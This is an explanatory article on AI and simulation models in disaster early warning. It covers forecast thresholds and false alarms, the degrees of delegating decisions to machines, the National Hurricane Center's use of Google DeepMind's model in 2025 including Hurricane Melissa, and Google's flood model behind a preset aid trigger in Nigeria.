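# AI simulation and early warning in emergencies, and the oversight needed before decisions are delegated

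## How warnings are produced and who decides on them

An early-warning system covers every step from the first signs of a hazard, such as a flood, storm, earthquake, drought or epidemic, to people getting out of its way. Instruments take measurements, a model turns them into a forecast, someone decides to warn, a message goes out, and the people who receive it act or don't. Emergency services and aid agencies use the same forecasts to decide when to evacuate a district, where to send crews and when to release money. Computers have done part of this work for decades, mostly with programs that few people would call artificial intelligence. Some newer systems do use AI, and a few systems, old and new, send warnings without a person deciding on each one.

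The time available for a human decision depends mostly on the hazard. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 324 papers on the subject and gives typical warning times. An earthquake often leaves only seconds between detection and impact. Floods and hurricanes leave hours to days, volcanoes may show signs days or weeks ahead, and a drought builds over weeks to months. Officials can discuss a drought forecast at several meetings, but an earthquake warning would come too late if someone had to make a phone call first.

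### The chain, link by link

**Observation** is already almost entirely automated, using river gauges, seismometers, radar and satellites. People decide where to put the instruments and who pays for them. These decisions matter because forecasting models can't fully make up for missing measurements. Tiggeloven and colleagues cite a count of 37 weather radar stations in Africa, compared with 636 in Europe and the United States, which together have a similar population and land area.

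**The model** comes next, and there are two kinds. A simulation model is a program that uses stated assumptions and starting data to compute how a hazard or a population would develop. For a flood, it uses physical equations to calculate where the water goes, given the rainfall, the slope of the land and the wetness of the soil. Engineers can read and dispute the assumptions. Developers train a learned model, which has no such equations, on years of past rainfall and river levels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded river levels.

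Learned models differ in how much a person specifies. In classical machine learning, as Tiggeloven and colleagues explain, the developer picks the inputs that should matter, such as soil moisture. A neural network, built from layers of simple connected computing units, learns useful features from the raw data. In the studies they reviewed, neural networks were dominant in earthquake work, while drought studies relied almost exclusively on classical methods. Some classical methods have the advantage that a person can follow how they reach a result.

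Simulation models need a lot of computing power at high resolution, and their accuracy depends on how well scientists understand the process being simulated. A learned model needs little computing power once trained, but it is based only on past data. It may therefore be poor at predicting floods larger than any on record, which are the ones people most want to be warned about.

Developers often combine physical simulations with learned models. *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, a panel summary from LEAP, a US research centre for AI and climate physics, describes a project in East Africa that does this. The project takes the output of a European global weather model, which is a physical simulation, and uses a learned model to refine it into local rainfall forecasts.

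A forecast should include an estimate of its uncertainty. The standard way to get one is an ensemble, which is a set of model runs with slightly different starting points or different models. Measurements of the atmosphere are never exact and small errors grow, so a single run can be badly wrong without any sign of it. If a river floods in 10 of 50 runs, the raw estimate is a 20% chance of flooding. Forecasters then check that estimate against past forecasts. If floods followed on about one in five of the days with a 20% forecast, the forecast is calibrated. An ensemble can still mislead when all its runs share a mistake, such as a wrong map of the riverbed, because the runs then agree on a wrong result. LEAP notes that regional physical models need so much computing that forecasters can produce only a few runs, and only a few forecasts of past dates to test the model on. Learned models need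 much less computing for both.

National weather organisations or governments generally authorise alerts, according to Context's *How effective are early warning systems when disasters strike?*, an explainer from a news site. The technology also allows other arrangements. Google runs a machine-learning flood model whose forecasts cover 80 countries, and according to LEAP some governments are happy for the company to alert the public directly, while others feed its output into their own forecasts or keep full control of what goes out. LEAP adds that in the United States a single emergency manager typically has to decide when and how to act.

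The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) report *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* describes a case that shows the normal division of labour, in which instruments and maps supply the evidence and people with a mandate make each decision. On 4 August 2024, unstable weather moved over Barbados as thousands of people were due at an open-air concert. The meteorological service issued a thunderstorm watch on its own, then raised it to a warning in coordination with the emergency management department and the Minister of Home Affairs. The authorities postponed the concert and cleared the venue.

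**Sending the message** can again be almost wholly automatic once someone has approved it. Wireless Emergency Alerts in the United States and ES-Alert in Spain both use cell broadcast, which sends a message to every phone in range of chosen masts without needing a list of numbers. Warnings also reach people through other channels. allAfrica (2026) reported on a tea farmer in Rwanda who learned of heavy rain 48 hours ahead through women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers. She reinforced her terraces, cleared the water channels and stored her dried leaves.

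**Protective action** is the part of the warning process that machines help with least. It can work well. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued its first messages within 10 minutes, and Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. But many people who receive warnings cannot act on them. Down To Earth's *One in three people unable to act on disaster warnings* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories. Of the adults who had been through a disaster in the previous five years, 80% had received at least one warning, and 36% of those warned could take no protective action. Among people who received one warning, 37% acted, compared with 64% of those who received three. Repetition probably helps, though people who get three warnings may also live in places where it is easier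 to leave.

Research on AI concentrates on the early stages of the warning chain. Tiggeloven and colleagues classed 55% of the papers they reviewed as work on risk knowledge (who and what is exposed to which hazard), 38% as observation and forecasting, 6% as communication and 1% as response. Only about a fifth of the study locations had an implemented system or a prototype. UNDRR's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems* recommends treating AI as an enabling technology and keeping human oversight over decisions that lives depend on.

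### How far warning systems reach, and what they achieve

UNDRR and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, published their latest global status report on 11 November 2026. According to Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana*, 136 countries, 70% of the total, say they have some capacity to warn of several kinds of hazard, 17 more than in March 2025. The Straits Times' *World faces months of exceptional heat as El Nino intensifies, UN warns* (2026) puts the number a decade earlier at 56. These counts rely on governments' own declarations, and "some capacity" is a low standard. As of June 2026, only 38 countries had cell broadcast fully working, and another 17 were close to it.

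The most quoted figure is that countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems recorded disaster mortality 6.1 times lower than countries with limited or moderate ones. They also had 3.2 times fewer people affected.

The nearly sixfold difference in deaths cannot all be credited to warning systems, because a country that can run a good one can usually also afford solid houses, drained streets, evacuation roads and hospitals, each of which would lower the death toll even without warnings. UNDRR's 2025 edition reports that warning systems are more comprehensive where national strategies for reducing disaster risk are more advanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of warnings from that of the strategies. Countries also differ in the hazards they face and in how well they count their dead. Global Issues' *Disaster risk reduction* (2022) gave the ratio as eight in that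 year's edition, compared with nearly six in the 2025 edition. More countries report each time, which changes the groups being compared, so the drop does not show that warnings have become less useful.

According to Europa Press, the 2026 report describes a "strong correlation", which is the right term. The 2025 edition's claim that warning systems are "demonstrably saving lives" needs other evidence. Comparing one country with itself over time is better in principle. Context gives the example of Mozambique, where Cyclone Idai did $3 billion of damage in 2019 and Cyclone Freddy did about $500 million in 2023, after the country had improved its warnings, although the storms themselves also differed. It is very plausible that warnings save lives, since events on the Japanese coast in July 2025 show how they would do so, but comparing countries does not establish how large the effect is.

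### Why no threshold removes both kinds of error

Any warning needs an action threshold, the probability or measured value above which a warning or protective action is due. Lowering the threshold reduces missed events, which occur without a warning, but increases false alarms, which are warnings with no event. Even a careful choice of threshold is therefore unlikely to eliminate both.

No warning threshold can prevent both false alarms and missed floods unless the forecast is perfect. If a calibrated forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding on each of 100 days, about 30 of those days will bring a flood and 70 won't, and the authority can't tell from the forecast which are which. An authority with its threshold at 20% will warn on all 100 days and issue about 70 false alarms. With the threshold at 40%, it will warn on none of them and miss about 30 floods. Moving the threshold reduces one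 error only by increasing the other, so to reduce both, forecasters need new information that separates the more dangerous days from the less dangerous ones.

Even counting the errors takes some judgement. Lightning struck several times within 5 kilometres of the Barbados concert ground that day, and a later analysis found that the storm could have hit the site if it had shifted slightly west. The thunderstorm warning was correct, but the evacuation was unnecessary if judged only by what hit the concert ground. UNDRR presents the case as a success, and simple arithmetic supports that view.

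### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avoid if the event happens. C is incurred whether or not the event happens, while the expected loss from not acting is pL. Damage that would happen either way doesn't affect the comparison. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when C < pL, so the rule is to act when p > C/L.

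Suppose an evacuation costs 1 million and would avoid a loss of 20 million if the disaster occurs. The threshold for evacuating is then a disaster probability of 1/20, or 5%. At that probability, 20 evacuations cost 20 million and, on average, one of them avoids a loss of 20 million. The authority breaks even, and no disaster follows the other 19 evacuations, although they were justified too. At a probability of 10%, 20 evacuations still cost 20 million but avoid 40 million in losses on average, even though 18 of them would look wasteful if judged individually.

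The rule also explains why one threshold doesn't suit everybody. The Rwandan farmer's precautions took little more than labour, so a small chance of heavy rain was reason enough to act. Closing a port is much more expensive and may call for a higher probability. Users can apply their own ratio if the probability is published, but a yes-or-no warning already reflects the issuer's ratio. LEAP similarly recommends weighing the cost of early action against the loss from inaction, and checking past forecasts under various costs and losses to see where they would have been worth using.

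The rule is difficult to apply because it needs calibrated probabilities and a common unit for lives and money. It also works on averages, which offers little reassurance to a mayor who will face such a choice once. Finally, it assumes that one party bears both C and L, but an official may be blamed for a needless evacuation and get little credit for a disaster that never happened, or the reverse.

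People may also stop listening to warnings after too many false alarms. To account for this, the calculation can include a cost D that arises only when the event does not happen. The condition becomes C + (1 − p)D < pL, or p > (C + D)/(L + D). If each false alarm does another 1 million of damage to public trust, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to about 9.5%. Nobody knows D precisely, but leaving it out is the same as assuming that false alarms do no damage to trust.

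### Rare events

Because disasters are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an event happens on 1 day in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of events but gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. Only about 9% of its alarms will be true.

Over 100,000 days there are 100 events, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 99,900 quiet days, or 999 times. So 95 of its 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. The detector is good, but quiet days outnumber event days so heavily that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

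Acting on such an alarm is still justified at the costs in the earlier example, because 9% is above the 5% threshold. If D were 1 million, 9% would be slightly too low to justify acting.

One remedy is to require a second detector of the same quality to agree. If its errors are independent of the first one's, false alarms fall from 999 to about 10, and roughly 90% of the joint alarms are true. However, the pair catches only about 90 of the 100 events, where one detector caught 95, so reducing false alarms again means missing more events. If the same electrical fault or bad data can cause errors in both detectors, the second adds much less than this calculation implies. A person who checks an alarm acts as a second detector, and the same conditions apply. The check is most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks and time to look at it.

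### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding on the individual case. Several levels of delegation lie between a system that only informs and one that acts, and the most useful way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person on duty does nothing.

| Degree | What the machine does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
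|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Produces a forecast or recommendation | Decides and carries out the decision | No warning |
| Approval (human in the loop) | Prepares the warning and waits | Must approve each one | No warning |
| Veto (human on the loop) | Issues the warning unless stopped | Watches and can stop it | The warning goes out |
| Automatic action | Issues the warning at the threshold | Sets the threshold beforehand, reviews afterwards | The warning goes out |

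Strictly speaking, a decision is delegated only when the system acts automatically or acts unless an official vetoes it. Requiring an official's approval protects against false alarms, but it can cause delay, and it can fail if the official is absent or unsure of their powers. A veto arrangement protects against delay, but the veto is useful only if there is time to use it, and in an earthquake there usually isn't. Which of these arrangements the law permits is a separate question.

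A preset trigger is a threshold agreed in advance that releases an agreed measure when it is reached. It belongs near the bottom of the table, although it need not involve a machine. Aid organisations use such triggers for anticipatory action, with the activities and the money also settled beforehand. Europa Press reports 146 such releases in 54 countries in 2025, which reached 9.6 million people with $119.9 million of prearranged finance. People still make the decision, but they make it months earlier, when they can debate C and L without a storm approaching.

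Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee a second judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against other available evidence. An officer might approve an evacuation order even though a gauge in plain view shows the river falling, or ignore callers reporting water in the street because the screen shows no alert. Over-trust is a broader term for relying on a system more than its reliability in the situation justifies, whether or not there is contrary evidence at hand. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to machine guidance in emergencies, including one with a robot as the guide.

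Missed events are harder to guard against. The detector in the example gives no alarm on 98,906 of 100,000 days, and it is wrong on only 5 of those days. An officer could work with it for decades without seeing it miss an event. When it does miss one, the only evidence may come from elsewhere, such as a phone call, and the officer's years of experience with the detector will be a reason to doubt the caller.

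## AI weather models in hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters usually have several days before a landfall, so they can check a model's output before anyone acts on it. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical cyclones in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, used AI weather models in its live forecasting for the first time. One of them, built by Google DeepMind, predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic storms more accurately than the centre's own forecasters at most lead times. Forecasters still use it only as guidance and write every official forecast themselves.

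### How a learned weather model works

Physical and learned weather models both start from an estimate of the current atmosphere. Developers usually train learned models on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physical model to fill the gaps between old observations. The most common choice is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the training data often starts in 1979. In training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict its state some hours later.

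To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next starting point. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and errors can build up from one step to the next. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes how two models handle this. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can cover ten days in ten 24-hour steps. FuXi switches between three versions tuned for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15.

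*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that learned models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. However, most still depend on a physical system to estimate the starting conditions.

Because these models need so little computing power, forecasters can run large ensembles. The best-known early AI models produced only one forecast at a time, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the ways the weather might develop. If a storm could turn either left or right, the average goes straight on. Newer models produce ensembles directly. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, and different noise gives a different forecast. FGN, the model behind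 the company's WeatherNext 2, combines four separately trained networks and introduces small learned variations within each (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*).

ECMWF and the US weather service also run their own learned models alongside their physical ones. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) became operational as a single forecast in February 2025 and as an ensemble that July. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NHC's parent agency, followed in December 2025 with a single forecast called AIGFS, an ensemble called AIGEFS, and a hybrid ensemble that combines learned and physical runs.

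### From model output to a signed forecast

NHC issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours, giving its position and maximum wind at eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tight timetable. The forecast based on conditions at 12:00 UTC goes out at 15:00, but the main US physical model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. The forecaster therefore uses the 06:00 run, shifted so that its prediction for 12:00 matches the storm's actual position. If that run put the storm 20 km too far west at 12:00, the rest of its predicted track moves about 20 km east.

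Hurricane forecasters receive forecasts from global physical models, higher-resolution regional hurricane models, simple statistical models and, since 2025, AI models. They also receive consensus forecasts, which combine several models. A plain consensus averages the models, while a corrected consensus gives more weight to those that have done well and tries to remove their known biases.

Forecasters turn all this into the official forecast without a fixed formula. On 27 October 2025, the day before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) described the new track as a blend of the corrected consensus, the average of DeepMind's ensemble and the other consensus models. The forecaster, named at the end of the document as Beven, also used aircraft measurements from inside the storm.

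For the US coast, NHC issues watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge, and warnings about 36 hours before. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) says that NHC also supplies forecasts to nearly 30 countries. During Melissa, these forecasts went to Jamaica's Meteorological Service, and local officials organised the evacuations. Google DeepMind adds that in its work with weather agencies elsewhere, only national authorities issue official warnings.

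### Errors in the 2025 season

After each season, NHC compares its forecasts with a reconstruction of every storm. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre, and intensity error is the difference in maximum sustained wind. The table gives average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, converted from the nautical miles and knots in Cangialosi and colleagues' report. Within each column, all forecasts cover the same cases, and the table uses the version of each model that forecasters had in time to use.

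| | Track, 24 h | Track, 72 h | Track, 120 h | Wind, 24 h | Wind, 72 h | Wind, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official NHC forecast | 58 km | 151 km | 312 km | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Google DeepMind, ensemble average | 49 km | 123 km | 321 km | 17 km/h | 27 km/h | 41 km/h |
| Corrected consensus | 58 km | 162 km | 301 km | 17 km/h | 33 km/h | 39 km/h |
| ECMWF physical model | 70 km | 190 km | 323 km | 27 km/h | 55 km/h | 65 km/h |
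| GFS physical model | 85 km | 238 km | 671 km | 24 km/h | 48 km/h | 60 km/h |
| US regional hurricane model (HFAI) | 84 km | 198 km | 334 km | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |

DeepMind's track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days and almost equal to it at four. At five days the official forecast was slightly more accurate, but a 9 km difference across 59 forecasts means very little, especially since they cover only a handful of storms and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors.

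In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had a larger advantage in predicting storm tracks, with an average five-day error of 162 km compared with 207 km for the official forecast. The official forecast was better at predicting wind speed at every lead time, for example by 19 to 24 km/h at three days.

Both organisations slightly overstate these results. In the National Weather Service's undated *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That matches the combined Atlantic track results for 2023–25, but not those for 2025 alone at lead times up to 96 hours. Google DeepMind says NHC found the company's model to be the top individual model for both track and intensity. It was the top individual model for Atlantic track at every lead time, but regional hurricane models had smaller wind errors at five days in the Atlantic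 and from 60 hours in the eastern Pacific.

The official forecasts also weren't independent of DeepMind's model, because NHC's forecasters had its output when making them. The official errors therefore partly reflect the forecasters' decisions to depart from that output.

DeepMind's model has kept its lead in track forecasting in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), covering the season up to 6 September. The model's track forecasts were better than all other publicly available guidance in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, and better than the NHC's own, according to these figures. The results are partial because the Atlantic season runs to the end of November. Its eighth cyclone, Hanna, was downgraded to a remnant low on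 30 September in the NHC's *Post-Tropical Cyclone Hanna Discussion Number 9* (2026).

### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa formed over the Caribbean on 21 October 2025 and came ashore near New Hope, Jamaica, a week later. The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) gives its peak wind as 306 km/h, which tied the Atlantic record. The hurricane killed 45 people in Jamaica and 95 across the region, and did an estimated $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica.

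Melissa's track was hard to predict because the winds steering the storm were weak and the models disagreed. The GFS had an average five-day error of more than 800 km because it kept forecasting a turn out to sea, according to a meteorologist quoted in Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. NHC specialist Brad Reinhart said in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that NHC's forecast from four days before landfall was off by 20 km.

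Rapid intensification is a rise in maximum wind of at least 56 km/h within 24 hours, and forecasters had usually predicted it only a day or two ahead. On 22 October, NHC explicitly forecast it three to four days ahead for the first time, for Melissa, according to Lowry in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*. The official forecast at that point predicted a stronger storm than most of the models did, including DeepMind's.

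DeepMind's ensemble soon predicted a stronger storm than the official forecast did. On 23 October, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm, the National Hurricane Center noted that all 50 DeepMind runs predicted that it would become at least a major hurricane (Category 3 or above on a five-step scale). The center's official forecast was for peak winds of 232 km/h (Category 4), and it noted that plenty of the runs went higher. A day later the center raised its forecast peak to 250 km/h, just short of Category 5, while most of the DeepMind runs reached Category 5.

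By the morning of 25 October, roughly 40 of the 50 runs reached Category 5. *NATL*, a forum thread about the storm (BobHarlem and ronjon, 2025), quotes the forecaster's reasoning from a National Hurricane Center (NHC) discussion: "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". The caution makes sense, because a path over Jamaica's mountains would have weakened the storm. The NHC soon did forecast a Category 5 landfall, and Reinhart credits it with giving nearly three days' notice. In the same discussion, the forecaster leaned towards the AI models for the track because they had performed best so far that season.

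Reinhart's averages for the whole storm show that DeepMind's track forecasts were as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better, and much more accurate than those of every other individual model. The official intensity forecast had smaller errors than all of the models up to four days ahead, but it was too low near landfall. Beven's forecast, issued about a day before landfall, predicted winds of 259 km/h for the following morning, and Melissa came ashore a few hours after that with winds of about 296 km/h.

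Google DeepMind says its model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica with 80% confidence five days ahead and near 100% three days ahead. The forecaster's discussion, written about three days before landfall, gives 40 out of 50, which is still 80%. The company may be counting a slightly later run, but its claim of near-certainty calls for some caution. One storm also can't show whether an 80% forecast is calibrated.

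Magnusson and Prates report in *Hurricane Melissa* that another learned model, ECMWF's AIFS ensemble, missed the storm's intensification altogether. Some runs of ECMWF's physical ensemble showed it, but none had pressure falling as low as observed. Both ensembles also turned the storm north too early. Training data may explain part of the difference between the two learned models. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and Google DeepMind says it trained its model on specialised cyclone datasets as well as on global weather. Melissa is therefore good evidence for Google DeepMind's model but not for AI models as a group.

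### Weather outside the training data

Hurricane Melissa tied a record. One would expect a learned model to fail on record storms because it is trained only on past data, while a physical model's equations apply just as well to wind speeds nobody has measured before.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that tested how well forecasts worldwide predicted later events that broke local heat, cold and wind records from 1979–2017. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three learned models that each produce a single forecast, underestimated both how often records fell and by how much. Their errors grew as the margin over the old record increased, and ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models have a structural limit in extrapolating beyond their training data.

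Van Velthoven and colleagues think this conclusion goes too far, because the three models had learned to predict an average. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and a given day has a one-in-three chance of reaching 43°C and a two-in-three chance of reaching 37°C. A model trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 39°C, which is below the record, even if it has learned the odds exactly. Anyone who checks only the days when the record was broken will find the forecast 4°C too low every time. An ensemble would show a record in about a third of its runs, which is enough to justify cheap precautions under the cost-loss rule.

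Wessel and colleagues instead tested ensembles on heat over land in 2022, comparing two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (a version of GenCast), with ECMWF's physical one. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of that year's heat records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's raw ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. WeatherNext 2 also improved on ECMWF's raw ensemble by 24% on a standard score for predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken.

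Statistically correcting the physical ensemble, as most weather services do, removes much of this gap. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, about the same as the learned models, but partly because it predicted too many records. The learned ensembles still scored better overall.

The evidence is weaker for wind, which matters more for hurricanes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's for 2022. The learned ensembles were better for heat and cold records at almost every lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme and the lead times longer. The test used grid cells of 1.5 degrees, about 165 km across near the equator. Melissa's eye was 19 km wide, so a grid that coarse can't represent the part of a hurricane that does most of the damage.

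Chalumeau and colleagues found that, for 41 cyclones in 2025, FGN gave a better probability forecast of the storm's position than ECMWF's physical ensemble in about 90% of cases. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. This seems to conflict with the good wind results in NHC's table. The difference is probably because Chalumeau and colleagues took the winds from gridded weather maps, whereas NHC received storm forecasts from a model that Google DeepMind had also trained on cyclone data.

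Researchers outside the companies have led this reply to Zhang and colleagues; Wessel's team, for example, works at universities in Leipzig and Exeter. The developers have responded mainly by changing their models, which now produce ensembles and, in Google DeepMind's case, are trained on extreme cyclones. The general claim that AI fails on unprecedented weather no longer holds for heat, but whether it holds for extreme wind is still unresolved.

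### What the forecaster adds, and what an average hides

NHC's Atlantic track errors at one to three days would have been smaller in 2025 if its forecasters had copied the average track from DeepMind's model. They couldn't have known this beforehand because the model was new to them, but the 2026 results so far are similar. If that continues, forecasters will have little reason to adjust the track at short lead times and will have to contribute in other ways.

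Forecasters still do well on intensity. Over 2023–25, NHC caught a larger share of rapid intensifications in both ocean basins than the models available in real time. DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season, so these results are limited evidence of how forecasters compare with it, but the 2025 wind errors and Hurricane Melissa both suggest that forecasters at least match it.

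Forecasters can also collect new measurements. In September 2025 the models disagreed about the path of Tropical Storm Imelda because Hurricane Humberto was close enough to affect it, and some early forecasts brought Imelda nearer to the US coast than it eventually came. Reinhart describes a research jet flying around both storms on a single flight, which nobody had done before, to collect more data for the models. An ensemble average is least useful when forecasts split like this, because it may fall between two groups of runs, where hardly any run predicts the storm will be.

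Someone also has to work out what a forecast means for people on the ground. Beven wrote in a forecast discussion that it made no practical difference whether Melissa hit Jamaica as a Category 4 or a Category 5, because both bring catastrophic wind damage. Cangialosi told CNN (2025) that no AI model would get a storm's track, intensity, structure or, more importantly, its impacts exactly right. Hogsett says research is still under way to help forecasters understand why a learned model produced a given forecast, and until they do, it will be hard for them to tell when to overrule it.

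Average error is a poor guide to how well a model will forecast a single dangerous storm. Suppose one model is 60 km off on each of ten storms, while another is 30 km off on nine of them and 300 km off on the tenth. The second has the better average, 57 km, but the first would have served people in the path of the tenth storm much better. Real errors are skewed in a similar way, and Cangialosi and colleagues found that in both basins a few very bad forecasts pull NHC's mean track error above its median. The average also gives an error over open ocean the same weight as an equal error at landfall that puts the eyewall over a different town than forecast.

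In 2025 NHC's average wind errors in the eastern Pacific were the lowest on record at 48 and 72 hours, but NHC badly underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen. Erick struck southern Mexico on 19 June as a Category 3, the basin's only hurricane landfall that year. The comparison between DeepMind's model and the forecasters leaves out Erick and the four storms before it, because the model wasn't available until later in the season.

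## AI flood forecasts and aid released on a preset trigger

Only a few percent of the world's watersheds (the land that drains to a given point on a river) have a gauge to measure the flow. Gauges are scarcest in poor countries, where most of the people at risk from floods live. River forecasters therefore often have nothing comparable to the aircraft measurements and long storm records that hurricane forecasters can use to check a new model. Google has built a machine-learning model to forecast floods on rivers without gauges. At least one aid scheme, in Nigeria, uses its forecasts to help decide when to release money before a flood arrives.

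### Forecasting a river that nobody measures

Engineers normally adjust a simulation model to each river, changing settings such as how quickly water drains through the soil until the simulated flow matches the flow measured by a gauge. They can't do this for rivers without gauges. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's method for forecasting floods on those rivers. Nature published the study in 2024 as *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*.

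The developers trained a single model on about 152,000 years of combined records from 5,680 gauged watersheds. For each watershed, the model received weather data and a description of the land, including its area, elevation and geology. By training on many different rivers, it learned how the link between weather and river flow depends on the land. The developers can then apply it to a river without a gauge by supplying the same kinds of weather and land data. In this study, the model received no river measurements as input, even where a gauge existed.

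The model uses long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory of earlier steps forward. Memory matters because a storm on soaked ground sends more water into the river than the same storm on dry ground. One LSTM processes the past 365 days of weather. Its final memory becomes the starting point for a second LSTM, which processes the weather forecast and predicts the river's flow for each day up to a week ahead. The model will probably fail to predict a flood if the weather forecast misses the rain that causes it.

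Nearing and colleagues compared Google's model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physical simulation that ECMWF runs for the European Union's emergency service. They tested Google's model only on gauges and years they had excluded from its training. GloFAS had an advantage because its test included some rivers and years that its engineers had used to calibrate it.

The study scored Google's model and GloFAS on precision (P), the share of predicted floods that happened, and recall (R), the share of actual floods that the system predicted. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). For floods of a size expected about once every two years (a two-year return period), Google's model had the higher same-day F1 score at 70% of gauges. The main result was that Google's five-day-ahead forecasts were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates for floods with return periods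 of one, two and five years.

Both systems still make many mistakes. For five-year floods, the average F1 score of Google's model ranged from 0.46 in the South West Pacific to 0.21 in South America, where GloFAS scored 0.15. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.21 means the model catches about a fifth of the floods and about four in five of its alarms are false. In Asia, Google's model wasn't measurably better than GloFAS for five-year and ten-year floods.

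Nearing and colleagues also tried to predict from a watershed's geography which of the two systems would perform better there, but largely failed. An official who gets two conflicting forecasts for an ungauged river therefore has little basis for choosing between them.

Coverage has grown well beyond the 80 or so countries of the 2023 study. Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, puts it at 150 countries, home to more than 2 billion people. The population figure counts people who live where forecasts exist, whether or not they receive a warning. Google Research has said that Flood Hub, the company's public forecast site, has verified data in just over 100 countries and relies elsewhere on "virtual gauges", forecast points where data is scarce. In March 2026 the company added forecasts of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead. Wittenberg (2026) reports in *Google uses news reports, AI to forecast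 flash flooding* that the company's researchers used AI to extract records of past floods from news reports.

Most of the evidence for the model comes from Google. In *How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*, Google claims that a newer version is as accurate seven days ahead as the old one was five days ahead. Researchers including ECMWF staff have since built their own learned river model, and in *AIFL* (2026) they call Google's model a strong benchmark for ungauged rivers. That is a good sign, though ECMWF staff also co-wrote the original Google study. A disaster agency would learn more from how often the live alerts for its own rivers had been right.

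### Who sets the trigger and who holds the money

Aid has traditionally arrived after a flood, once someone has assessed the damage and raised the money. Anticipatory action moves these decisions forward.

In Nigeria, government agencies and aid organisations wrote a joint plan for floods on the Benue River in Adamawa State and approved it in July 2025. According to Anticipation Hub (2025), a platform for organisations working on anticipatory action, the plan's trigger uses data from GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub. The money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) and the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund. According to allAfrica, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, manages both funds.

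On 8 September, GloFAS forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki within five days. That exceeded the agreed threshold, according to the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. CERF then released $5 million and the Nigerian fund $2 million to help up to 350,000 people. More than half of the money went on cash payments, and the rest on measures such as health care, clean water, shelter and warning messages.

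Someone can presumably still stop a release after the forecast crosses the threshold. OCHA is in the best position to stop it because it manages the funds, and an agency such as WFP can hold back individual payments. The Nigerian Red Cross had its own flood plan in 2024, and its staff compared forecasts from GloFAS, the national weather agency and others before activating it, according to the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). Such a check is short compared with a lead time of several days.

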